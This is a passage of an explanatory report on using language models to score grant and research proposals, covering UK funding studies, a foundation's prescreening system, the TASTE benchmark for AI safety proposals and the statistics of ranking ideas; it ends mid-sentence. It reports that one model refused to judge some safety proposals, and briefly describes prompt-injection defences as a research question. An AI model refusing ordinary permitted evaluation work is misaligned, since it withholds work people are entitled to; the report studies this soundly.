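### UK applications from 2023

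In a much larger second study, from September 2026, Thelwall and colleagues obtained 2,267 applications from four UKRI funding calls in 2023, two from its council for economic and social research and two from its council for engineering and physical sciences. UKRI kept the applications in a secure environment without internet access, so the researchers could not use commercial models. They used six open models: Gemma 3 in four sizes from 1 to 27 billion parameters, and DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 with 32 billion each.

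The models received only the sections on the project's vision and approach, while the human reviewers could also read about the team, budget, ethics and data management. For the Gemma models, Thelwall and colleagues wrote a short and a long set of instructions, combined each with five slightly different wordings of the request, and averaged the ten scores. Averaging allows finer distinctions. For example, an application that gets a 4 four times and a 5 once averages 4.2, just above one that always gets a 4.

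The raw scores were too high and too close together. In the first engineering call, the human reviewers' averages had a mean of 4.37 and a standard deviation of 0.82, compared with 4.70 and 0.29 for the largest Gemma model. Thelwall and colleagues therefore compared only the rankings. The largest Gemma model did best, and the two models that reason before answering did consistently worse at matching the outside reviewers. These are the average correlations over the four calls:

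| | Outside reviewers | Panel members |
|---|---|---|
| Two people with each other | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B with one person | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 27B with the average of several people | 0.26 | 0.17 |

The fair comparison is between the model's 0.19 and the reviewers' 0.24, which makes the model slightly worse than an individual reviewer. The model's 0.26 doesn't show that it is better, because that figure compares it with an average of several people's scores, which is less noisy and so easier for anyone to match.

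These correlations are low partly because individual reviewers' scores are noisy. The earlier reasoning about conference committees implies that one reviewer's scores would correlate at √0.24, or 0.49, with the average of a very large number of reviewers, and the model's scores would correlate with that average at 0.19/0.49, or 0.39. On this estimate, the model's scores provide useful information about expert opinion, though less than one more reviewer would.

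The comparison with panel members probably makes the model look worse than it is. Panel members had read the same outside reviews before scoring, so their agreement isn't independent. They also scored only shortlisted applications, and the narrower range makes any ranking harder to match.

Thelwall and colleagues report that the model's pairwise accuracy, measured against the reviewers' average scores, was 57% to 61%, depending on the funding call.

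They consider this too weak to replace the panel, but they think funders could use model scores to pick out the weakest applications for quick rejection, to replace one of the outside reviewers, or as a second opinion where the reviewers may be biased. A model might also decide alone on emergency funding or on grants too small to justify the experts' time. They warn that applicants might start writing for the model, and that a funder that relies on one takes over some responsibility that academics now hold.

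Larger models might do better. Sandström and Thelwall cite earlier research in which medium-sized open models were nearly as good as ChatGPT at judging academic work, so the gain might be small. But the newest commercial models are much stronger than those in either study, and nobody has published a comparable test of them on national grant applications. Results from other settings vary widely. For proposals to use equipment at one physics facility, Thelwall and colleagues report correlations between models and experts of 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the year and the tool.

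### Prescreening at the "la Caixa" Foundation

*AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish charity, uses language models to reject some applications for biomedical grants before outside reviewers see them. The foundation receives 500 to 700 applications a year and has recently funded 5% to 7% of them, with grants of up to €1 million. About 200 outside reviewers normally score the applications, and around 80 applicants go on to interviews.

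The system uses three language models built for biomedical text, which are far smaller than chat models and sort texts instead of writing them. The foundation trained them on the full text of past applications and the reviewers' scores. Each model places a new application in a top, middle or bottom class, and the system flags it only if all three place it in the bottom class. The models measure only how closely an application resembles earlier ones with low scores, not whether it meets any criteria for quality.

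Two people who have served on the foundation's selection committees then check each flagged application. If either has a reasonable doubt about removing it, the application goes to full review. This check is also a legal safeguard, because European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing.

| | 2022 (trial only) | 2023 (in use) |
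|---|---|---|
| Applications | 546 | 493 |
| Flagged by all three models | 116 | 98 |
| Restored by the human checkers | 30 | 35 |
| Removed | 86 | 63 |
| Removed applications that won a grant | 1 | unknown |

In 2022, the foundation ran the system alongside its normal process without acting on the results, to see how many successful applications it would have removed. Of the 86 applications it would have removed, one won a grant. Roughly one applicant in twenty succeeds, so removing 86 at random would have eliminated about four winners. The system therefore seems better than chance, but the numbers are too small to estimate how much better.

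None of the 30 applications that the human checkers restored reached the interviews, and the checkers agreed to remove the one flagged application that won a grant. The foundation had also mixed in 13 applications that no model had flagged. One of these also won a grant, and the checkers would have removed it. Both funded projects were very different from what normally succeeds in the programme. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues argue that such cases show how important the checkers are, but the cases also show that checkers who take a quick look at an unusual project can make the same mistake as the models.

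The checkers worried that knowing an application had been flagged would bias them against it. The foundation says they should favour restoring applications, since an unnecessary review does much less harm than losing a project. Some checkers also questioned whether removing so few applications was worth the effort. In 2023, the system spared the outside reviewers 13% of the applications but required two quick checks for each of the 98 it flagged.

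Once the system was in use, the foundation could no longer measure the system's most important error, which is removing an application that would have won a grant. The 63 applications removed in 2023 never had a full review. The foundation retrains the models every year and plans to treat removed applications as examples of the bottom class. A mistaken removal could then teach the models to reject similar applications, unless the people who prepare the data catch it.

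As of 2024, applicants could not appeal against removal or revise and resubmit their applications. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues call this a major concern and recommend an appeal route. They also want better explanations of why the models flag an application. The existing charts show which sections raised or lowered its score, but not what was wrong with them.

### A tournament at Stanford Impact Labs

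Stanford Impact Labs, which funds research on social problems, tried a model on the harder task of choosing a shortlist. It receives more than 70 letters of interest a year. Academics, practitioners and staff normally cut these to about 15, which specialists then examine. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a system in which several agents first prepare material on each proposal by reviewing the literature, surveying similar work and assessing the plan from an academic and a practical point of view.

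Another agent then reads two proposals with all this material, recommends one and explains why. The funder had found that analysing proposals one at a time didn't help it decide between them. It ran more than 1,000 comparisons and used Elo ratings to turn the results into a ranking. There are 2,415 possible pairs of 70 proposals, but Elo ratings don't require comparing every pair.

Before starting, the funder assessed the risks and adopted several safeguards. It told applicants about the system and let them opt out, protected their data, and kept people responsible for reviewing every proposal. In the 2025–2026 round, it ran its usual process first and did not show decision-makers the system's reports until they were about to settle the final shortlist. This made it easier to see what the reports added.

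The system took two days and cost about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual first round. In a test on more than 200 past applications, it was as good as the human generalists at identifying the proposals that eventually won funding, although its shortlists differed somewhat from theirs. The generalists had an advantage in this test, because their rankings had helped determine which proposals could win. But contamination may have helped the system, since funded projects appear in publications and on websites. The funder built the system and gives no accuracy figures, so the claim of equal performance needs an independent check.

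The written reports were useful beyond the ranking. They included points about borderline proposals that human reviewers had missed, helped the funder find suitable specialists and suggested interview questions. This fits evidence from conferences that models' comments are more dependable than their verdicts. The funder also found that the system might change decisions more in some fields or for some research methods than others, and it couldn't yet tell whether that would be bias or an improvement.

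### What funders allow

Most funders that use AI in grant review use it to find reviewers. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues give examples from China, Russia, Canada and Norway, where systems match applications with experts and some also check for conflicts of interest.

Rules on judging applications are much stricter. By 2024, NIH and the Australian Research Council had banned reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write reviews, because of concerns about accuracy, confidentiality and bias. A group of UK research funders also wanted to keep generative AI out of peer review, but was open to other uses if people acknowledged them. Running an open model inside the funder's own secure system, as in the UKRI study, addresses the concern about confidentiality but not those about accuracy and bias.

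### Removing the weakest and picking the strongest

Thelwall and colleagues see removing weak applications as a promising use for models, as do Sandström and Thelwall. Human reviewers also seem to find it easier to identify weak applications than to pick the best. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016), pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones.

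However, reviewers would show a gap like this even if they guessed. Suppose two reviewers each pick a random fifth of the applications to fund. On average, each will agree with 80% of the other's rejections but only 20% of the other's choices, because both reject most applications. High agreement about poor applications is therefore weak evidence that reviewers can recognise them.

The UK results provide some support for using models to screen applications. Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.26 with people's scores across all applications but 0.17 on the shortlist, which is what we would expect if the model were better at separating weak applications from good ones than at ranking the good ones. But part of the drop comes from the shortlist's narrower range and the change from outside reviewers to panel members. Thelwall and colleagues don't report how many applications in the model's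 bottom tenth won grants, which would be a more direct test.

A better reason to start with screening is that human reviewers can correct one kind of mistake. If the model passes a weak application, they can still reject it, and the funder loses only their time. If the model picks winners instead, the funder spends grant money on its mistakes. Screening also requires less precision. A funder that removes the bottom 15% of applications and funds the top 5% can tolerate large ranking errors, as long as few of the best applications land in the bottom 15%.

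A model trained on past decisions may rank an original project at the bottom because it resembles nothing that has succeeded before, and people who check the ranking quickly may agree. A funder that is mainly looking for a few exceptional projects could then lose some of the applications it most wants to see, even with a cautious filter.

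## Judging AI safety research proposals

In August 2026, Baig and colleagues released TASTE, which they describe as the first benchmark of how well language models evaluate AI safety research. A large funder can test a judge model against decades of its own decisions, but alignment research is younger, and experts often have to assess it without an agreed measure of success. Baig and colleagues therefore collected new judgements from researchers. For each of 92 pairs of proposals, a model has to pick the one that an experienced researcher preferred. The best of the 19 models tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

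### Building the benchmark

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which one or two people spend four months on an empirical safety project. They had Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that could have led to these proposals.

One of the questions concerns prompt injection, which means planting text in a document to make a language model that reads it follow the planter's instructions. A team's defences keep scoring well on its tests, but in real use they fail against new attacks that look nothing like the test set. The team suspects it is measuring something other than real robustness, and asks what research would help. One proposal might measure how quickly a defence's score drops as attacks become less like the test set.

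TASTE kept 45 questions, including some its authors wrote. Opus 4.6 drafted 80 short proposals for each question, then graded them and kept 20. An agent chose three of the 20, looking for variety and for similarity to the human-written proposals. The model then polished the resulting 135 proposals to between 200 and 250 words each. Because a model had already selected every proposal in TASTE, a model that can't choose among them might still be able to reject the worst of the original drafts.

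Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the finalists, four to each question. They were told to imagine they were choosing projects for the next group of fellows, and not to worry about how well a proposal answered its question, since all the proposals did that well enough. Of the 1,071 overall scores, only 20 were 5s and almost half were 1s or 2s, which under the rubric meant that the idea would be weak coming from a human.

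The researchers first worked alone and reported their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Then they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Two pairs discussed each question, so Baig and colleagues could compare the two pairs' revised scores. Agreement between pairs is a stricter test than agreement between partners, who may simply have persuaded each other, as members of the simulated NIH panels seem to have done.

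The benchmark paired two proposals only if the same researcher had scored them at least two points apart after discussion and had reported strong confidence in both scores. The proposals in a pair could answer different questions. These rules gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Capping each proposal at ten appearances left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

### When researchers agree

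Before discussion, two researchers who scored the same proposals agreed on which was better only slightly more often than two coin tosses would.

| Scores compared | Agreement with the other discussion pair | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Individual scores, any confidence | 53% | 328 |
| Individual scores, strong confidence | 59% | 70 |
| After discussion, any confidence | 49% | 285 |
| After discussion, strong confidence | 68% | 58 |
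| The same, with scores at least two points apart | 83% | 18 |
| Final benchmark, including pairs from different questions | 77% | 85 |

Discussion alone didn't increase agreement, which was slightly lower afterwards with all confidence levels counted together. Among strongly confident researchers, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but there were so few comparisons that the difference could easily be chance. Baig and colleagues found that averaging two partners' original scores gave only 57%, and they take this as a sign that discussion adds something averaging doesn't, but that result is based on equally few comparisons. The evidence is better for discussion and strong confidence together, because the rise from 53% to 68% is larger than chance would usually produce.

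After discussion, the researchers were strongly confident in only about a fifth of the comparisons, and on the rest they agreed less than half the time. Most pairs of proposals like these therefore had no expert consensus for a model to match, and TASTE covers only the clearest cases.

The 77% is an estimate because often no researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals in a pair. Baig and colleagues instead drew one score at random for each proposal from the researchers in the other discussion pair and checked which proposal scored higher. This method probably understates agreement, since the two scores may come from different people, one stricter than the other. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, they report 83% agreement. But they also tested their filters on the same scores that went into the benchmark, which may have inflated the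 estimate.

Even a perfect judge wouldn't score 100%, because some of the labels must be wrong. Suppose the labels and the other researchers' scores are equally reliable and make independent errors. If each is right with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 0.77 gives a p of about 0.87, so a judge that always picked the proposal researchers would prefer on reflection would score about 87%. If the labels are more reliable than the other scores, as the filtering was meant to ensure, that judge would score higher.

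### Why they disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique will work in new settings | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
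| Both researchers found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered its question | 5% |
| Other causes | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or gaps in knowledge of the literature. Clearer proposals and a literature search would prevent many of these, and a model could help with both even if it judged proposals poorly.

The two largest causes are harder to fix. In one discussion, a researcher favoured a proposal to check whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces because it was the simplest first step and she hadn't seen it done. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred a proposal with a more specific idea about what the traces might be. They understood each other, but their rankings barely changed. Running the experiment could show whether the traces exist, but it wouldn't settle how much novelty should count.

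### How the models did

The models received the same rubric as the researchers. In the main test, a model predicted which of two proposals a particular researcher had scored higher and gave a probability. Baig and colleagues averaged its answers over both presentation orders and over versions with and without the original questions. They ran each model at its highest available reasoning setting.

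Fable 5 scored highest at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Opus 5 scored 51%, GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was last at 41%. The margin of error was about ten percentage points, so only Fable 5 was distinguishable from guessing, and only barely. The newest model tested was Opus 5, released on 24 July 2026.

Fable 5's 60% is the best of 19 results, and if 19 models all guessed independently, the best would also score about 60% on average. The 19 actual scores average 52% and are spread about as widely as scores from guessing would be. This comparison is rough because similar models tend to make the same mistakes, but it means the main results alone don't show that any model is skilled at the task.

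Two further results suggest that Fable 5 has some ability to judge proposals. Its accuracy rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time, which is harder. No other model improved with more reasoning in both formats. Fable 5 also scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, when it could see those questions. Someone guessing would do that well about once in a thousand attempts. Baig and colleagues report 38 results of this kind, two for each model, so the highest would look impressive even if every model were guessing, but 69% would still be unusual.

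The models did badly on the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 31% of them when it could see the question, and the 19 models averaged about 33%, well below chance. The other researchers agreed with 82% of the labels on these pairs. The models may have done badly because they judged how well each proposal answered the question, despite instructions in the rubric not to. This was the main basis for 42% of their written justifications when two proposals shared a question, compared with 5% when the questions differed. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the accuracy of five leading models rose by an average of 17 percentage points, or about three of the 18 pairs.

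If this finding holds up on more pairs, it matters for anyone who asks a model for many answers to one question and then asks a model to choose between them. The judge may reward the proposal that follows the request most closely, while a researcher might prefer one that addresses a better, related problem. Removing the question isn't a complete remedy, because Fable 5's accuracy on proposals with different questions fell from 69% to 61% when the questions were removed. It may be better to show the questions only when they differ.

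The order of the proposals affected some models much more than others. When Baig and colleagues swapped the two proposals, Qwen3.7-Max's probability changed by 25 percentage points on average and Fable 5's by only four. Some of Qwen3.7-Max's change was random, since its answers moved by 16 points when it was given the same pair twice in the same order. Models whose answers changed more after a swap tended to be less accurate, even though averaging over both orders had removed the direct effect of order.

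Giving a model the rubric usually helped. Fable 5, for example, scored 46% without it and 60% with it. Adding examples of the researchers' earlier scores and comments helped less reliably, raising Kimi K3 from 59% to 66% but lowering Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. In their justifications, models often used the examples to infer which techniques a particular researcher liked. That may help predict that researcher's scores, but it is a poor way to judge a proposal.

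In another experiment, Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more tractable and which was more novel. The models' answers on importance had correlations of 0.56 to 0.83 with their own overall preferences, but only 0.07 to 0.23 with the researchers' preferences. Their answers on novelty had correlations of 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences and little or none with their own. So the models could detect something associated with the researchers' preferences, but they gave it almost no weight when choosing between proposals. Picking whichever proposal a model considered more novel might have matched the researchers' preferences better than the model's overall choice did. This would need testing on new pairs, because with this many correlations calculated on 92 pairs, some will be high by chance.

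Fable 5 also refused to judge some proposals. Baig and colleagues replaced the missing judgments with its answers to other versions of the same comparison or, if there were none, with Opus 4.8's answers. The refusals affected only 9 of 184 results, but safety proposals often discuss how systems fail or how to attack them, so a larger triage system would need a similar fallback.

### Objections to TASTE

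The benchmark's small size widens the margin of error and also lets a few proposals strongly affect the scores. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, so a model that misjudges one of them can get several pairs wrong. On the 52 pairs without these four proposals, the researchers' estimated accuracy falls to about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%. This narrows the gap between them from 17 points to eight, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Haiku 4.5, a small model, drops from a surprising 56% to 40%.

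The labels also come from few people. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, and three researchers, including that one, supplied 79. Other researchers' scores support most of these labels, so the labels don't just reflect personal quirks. But all ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and Baig and colleagues acknowledge that other safety researchers might have different preferences.

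Another objection is that the results describe quick first impressions. The researchers had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal, and the models couldn't search the web. Both might do considerably better with more time and access to earlier papers. Triage of thousands of ideas would probably rely on quick impressions too, but a final choice between two four-month projects would not.

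In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two proposals from an earlier system into the real selection for the fellowship, without telling the reviewers that a model had written them. The proposal about making models' written reasoning more faithful came last, and the one about monitoring AI agents came 37th out of 74. None of the reviewers, who had up to 30 minutes, noticed that a model had written them. Baig's team takes this partly as a sign that models can write good proposals and partly as a sign of how limited such reviews are. The trial is weak evidence about typical model-written proposals, because people had picked these two from 40.

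The comparison between people and models may also be unfair because only the researchers could discuss the proposals. Before discussion, a single researcher's scores barely agreed with anyone else's. Baig's team replies that a reasoning model can already use extra thinking time to check and revise its assessment, and that varying this time is a more principled test than having copies of a model discuss the proposals. They accept that a more precise conclusion would be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. They also expect some arrangement of several models to raise the scores.

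Fable 5's 60% comes from pairs with a clear preference, while the 53% agreement between researchers working alone comes from all pairs of proposals for the same question, most of them close calls. The two figures therefore don't show that the model beats a single researcher. A fair test would have new researchers judge the 92 pairs alone, in the same time and with the same rubric.

The most serious objection to TASTE is that a model can agree with experts and still be wrong. Baig and colleagues, who have no better label than expert judgement, answer that a model that predicts researchers' judgements would still be useful because it could replace some of their feedback. That is a reasonable case for using the benchmark to save researchers' time, but it doesn't show that the preferred projects would produce better research. Si and colleagues found little sign that scores given before a project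 predict its outcome, and TASTE has only scores of that kind.

### Choosing the next step in a project

Models have done better on some tests of other parts of research judgement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test based on decisions made within a project. Between January and March 2026, Anthropic researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher chose a direction that took the work off course before it recovered.

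Claude models saw the work up to a certain point in a research session and suggested what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the suggestion or the researcher's actual choice was better. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

These figures don't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic selected moments when the researcher's choice had turned out badly. Even an ordinary suggestion had a good chance of winning. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. A model that wins 64% of comparisons when the researcher chose badly and 20% when the researcher chose well would match the researcher overall only if about two thirds of the researcher's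 decisions were bad.

The second set of moments also helps to check the grader. A Claude model might favour suggestions that sound like its own, but the 20% shows that it doesn't choose them regardless of quality. It could still favour them in closer cases. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the grader also had to predict their results. It had information about the failure of the researcher's choice, but none about problems the alternative would have run into.

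The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because the moments and method stayed the same. It suggests that newer models give better advice when a project has gone wrong. But a model could be good at diagnosing a crashed training run and still be unable to identify which safety projects deserve four months of work. Anthropic says large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

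### Rating arguments instead of proposals

Much alignment research depends on arguments about questions that no experiment can settle soon, such as whether evidence from today's models applies to much more capable ones. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) test whether models can judge such arguments. They reason that people who disagree about a philosophical conclusion can often agree on whether a particular objection to it is good.

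Each item in the dataset pairs a text that takes a position with a critique of that text. Experts rate how central the critique's target is to the position, how strongly the critique damages it, whether its claims are correct, whether it is clear and how much of it is irrelevant. They also give an overall score from 0 to 1.

In one text, a moral conclusion is supposed to follow from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains a moral claim. Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Claude Opus 4 wrongly accepted the critique and rated its strength at 0.9. Another critique correctly places the moral claim in the second premise, since calling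 all of her beliefs true includes calling her moral beliefs true. It received overall scores of 0.95, 1 and 1.

This skill matters for reviewing proposals because an alignment proposal often depends on an argument that we could learn something about future systems from its experiment. A judge that accepts a bad argument because it sounds familiar will overrate the proposals that depend on it. But a proposal with a sound argument can still be a bad project, and the ratings don't cover whether two people could finish the work in four months or whether somebody has already done it.

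The dataset also has a weakness that TASTE avoids. Cooper and colleagues warn that its model-written critiques are mostly weak, while the long critiques they wrote themselves are almost always strong. A judge could therefore do well by recognising the writing style. In TASTE, the same system wrote every proposal, so a judge can't infer a proposal's quality from its source.

By August 2026, the dataset had grown from 951 critiques to 1,461. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) combines it with two other tests into a single score, with the critiques counting for 60%. Redwood Research developed the index in collaboration with Anthropic. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a model's score on the critiques is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts'.

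Another 20% measures whether a model's beliefs and preferences are logically consistent. For example, a model shouldn't consider two claims together more likely than either one alone. The last 20% consists of 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory in situations where others can predict a model's behaviour or where it interacts with copies of itself. Guessing would get 40% of these right, according to Epoch AI, but the index adjusts for this so that a score of 0 means no skill.

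Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, 73.6 out of 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the practical maximum is about 91, because the experts' ratings are noisy. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues expect the models to start reaching the limit of the rated-arguments part in about a year. Fable 5 already gets 98% of the decision theory questions right.

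Opus 5 leads the index but scored 51% on TASTE, where Fable 5 came first. This may be because judging arguments and choosing projects are different skills, or because TASTE is too small to rank the models reliably. When Baig and colleagues asked Opus 5 for its own judgement instead of a prediction of a particular researcher's, its TASTE score rose to 62%, the joint highest with that wording. This 11-point difference between two versions of the instructions suggests giving little weight to Opus 5's position on TASTE.

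The index can't replace TASTE as a test of a triage system. A perfectly consistent judge could still prefer dull projects, and very little safety research requires reasoning about copies of oneself. But the index is precise enough to measure progress that TASTE would miss, since the 95% margin of error on Opus 5's score is 2.1 points out of 100.

### Predicting citations

Citation counts provide far more data than experts can. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) made 720,341 pairs of papers published up to 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train judge models to pick the more cited paper from the two titles and abstracts.

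Training raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B from 70% to 83% on pairs of older papers, counting an answer as correct only if it was right with the two papers in either order. The score also rose from 72% to 83% on pairs of papers from 2025, which the model hadn't trained on, so what it learned carried over to newer work. But GPT-5.4 scored 82% on the older pairs without this training, so a strong general model could already do almost as well. GPT-5.4 may also have memorized which of the older papers became famous.

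*TastyBench*, a 2025 project by Parv Mahajan and two co-authors, concludes that frontier models are quite bad at predicting how quickly papers gather citations. The project ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for mathematics, coding and reasoning by citation speed. Models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compared short summaries of the papers' methods, and their choices were used to produce an Elo ranking.

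The difference in difficulty probably explains much of the conflict. Tong and colleagues compared papers with very different citation counts, drawn from broad fields in which some topics attract far more readers than others. The papers in the smaller study were all about one narrow topic, and their summaries left out most of the clues an abstract would contain. GPT-4's predictions of survey experiments showed a similar drop in accuracy when the experiments all tested interventions on the same outcome. Choosing among alignment proposals is closer to the narrow test, because a funder may already have decided to support one kind of work, such as better ways of measuring deception.

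A model trained on citations to judge proposals could mislead funders of alignment research in particular. It would tend to favour work that many machine learning researchers can use, such as a more efficient training method, over a safety result that matters to a few teams. It would also miss work that is valuable for persuading a company not to do something. Because the model learns from the abstracts of finished papers, its training data leaves out ideas that failed. *TastyBench* acknowledges that citations may be a flawed measure of research taste.

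Publication decisions are another large source of labels. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) uses them to train a judge without a written rubric. Such a judge would learn what editors accept, which reflects soundness better than citations do. But alignment researchers publish much of their work on forums and company blogs, where no editor rejects the weaker pieces, so there are fewer decisions to learn from.

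The benchmarks of machine learning ideas described earlier avoid the problem of taste by using measured results. Some alignment work can be tested the same way, by having agents run the experiments. For the rest, TASTE is still the closest match to a funder's decision, although 92 pairs are too few to show whether a model would do better than choosing at random.

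## What a given accuracy is worth when ranking thousands of ideas

A judge that is right 60% of the time is little help in choosing between two ideas. It can be more useful when there are thousands, because a funder then takes only the top of the ranking. Suppose a funder of alignment research has 10,000 ideas and enough resources for 100 of them. The judge's value is how much better its top 100 are than 100 ideas picked at random, which can be calculated with a few standard formulas.

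### From accuracy to value

Assume that every idea has a true value and a score from the judge, and that the two are jointly normal with correlation r. This means that each follows a bell curve across the pool, and that average value rises steadily with the score, with the same scatter at every level. The formula used earlier for conference committees then links the correlation to the pairwise accuracy a on randomly drawn pairs:

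$$a = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}, \qquad r = \sin\left(\pi\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

An accuracy of 60%, the best model's score on TASTE, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. The researchers' estimated 77% corresponds to about 0.75.

An idea whose score is one standard deviation above the mean has, on average, a value only r standard deviations above the mean. If the funder takes the top share p, the average value of the chosen ideas is therefore

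$$r \cdot \frac{\varphi(t)}{p}$$

standard deviations above the mean, where t is the cut-off that a share p of a bell curve exceeds and φ(t) is the height of the curve there. For the top 1%, t is 2.33 and the fraction is 2.67.

| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation r | Average value of the chosen 100 (standard deviations above the mean) | How many of the truly best 100 they include |
|---|---|---|---|
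| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 55% | 0.16 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 2.0 | 31 |
| 100% | 1 | 2.7 | 100 |

At 60% accuracy, the chosen ideas would on average be as valuable as an idea at the 79th percentile of the pool. But about 20 of the 100 chosen would be worse than the pool's average, and the funder would miss 94 of the best 100.

Small improvements in the judge matter more than large increases in the number of ideas. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, applied the same kind of model to drug discovery, where companies screen huge numbers of molecules to find a few that will work in patients. They found that a change of 0.1 in the correlation between a laboratory test and the clinical outcome could offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of molecules screened. Similarly, if the funder collected 100,000 ideas instead of 10,000,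 the average value of the chosen 100 would rise from 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations, but raising the judge's accuracy from 60% to 63% would produce the same gain. The extra ideas would also need to be as good as the first 10,000 and different from them.

This sensitivity makes small benchmarks a serious problem. TASTE's margin of error is plus or minus ten percentage points, so the correlation could be anywhere from 0 to 0.59, and the gain anywhere from 0 to 1.6 standard deviations.

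### When a few ideas are worth far more than the rest

A bell curve may understate how much research ideas differ. Suppose instead that value is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, with standard deviation σ. When σ is 1, an idea at the 99th percentile is worth about ten times as much as the median idea. When σ is 2, it is worth about 100 times as much. Taking logarithms doesn't change which of two ideas is better, so the link between accuracy and correlation still holds if r now refers to the logarithm of value. The average value of the chosen ideas, divided by the average for the whole pool, is

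$$\frac{\Phi(r\sigma - t)}{p}$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x.

| Pairwise accuracy | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 4.4 times |
| 77% | 2.6 times | 5.7 times | 20 times |
| 100% | 3.4 times | 9.2 times | 37 times |

With σ = 1, a funder using the 60% judge would get as much from 100 ideas as from about 220 chosen at random. That is a large gain from a cheap ranking, although a perfect judge would do four times better. But few funders choose at random, and the advantage could disappear if the model were compared with staff who already pick ideas well.

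### What a shortlist loses

A funder might use the model only to shorten the list before experts read it. The next table shows how many of the 100 truly best ideas this filter would discard. The numbers are the same whether the ideas' values follow a normal or a lognormal distribution.

| Ideas kept for the experts | Best 100 lost at 60% accuracy | Best 100 lost at 77% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 4 | fewer than 1 |
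| 5,000 | 20 | fewer than 1 |
| 2,000 | 51 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 69 | 15 |

Removing the bottom fifth with the 60% judge loses few of the best ideas, but keeping only the top fifth loses about half of them. That loss is serious if the experts have time to read all 10,000 ideas. If they can read only 2,000, a random sample would include about 20 of the best 100, so the filter more than doubles how many of the best ideas they see.

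### Why the chosen ideas disappoint

The ideas at the top of any ranking will usually turn out worse than their scores suggest. An idea can score highly because it is good or because the judge happened to overrate it, and choosing the highest scores selects for both. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

They illustrated it with three options whose estimated values each have a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the highest estimate will exceed that option's true value by 0.85 on average. If their true values are one unit apart, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time but overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average. The original paper reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler fixed in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

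The choice may still be the best one available, but the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) explains that believing the estimate of its value is a mistake.

When a weak judge ranks 10,000 ideas, the top ones can be much worse than their scores suggest. Suppose each score is the idea's true value plus an independent error. Real differences in value then account for a share r² of the variation in scores, which is less than 10% for the 60% judge. Its top 100 ideas would appear to be 8.6 standard deviations of true value above the average, but would really be 0.8 above. For the 77% judge, the figures would be 3.6 and 2.0. Authors who write for the judge would widen the gap between scores and true value.

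The remedy is to shrink each score towards the average of the pool. If the pool's average is m, an idea with score s gets the adjusted score

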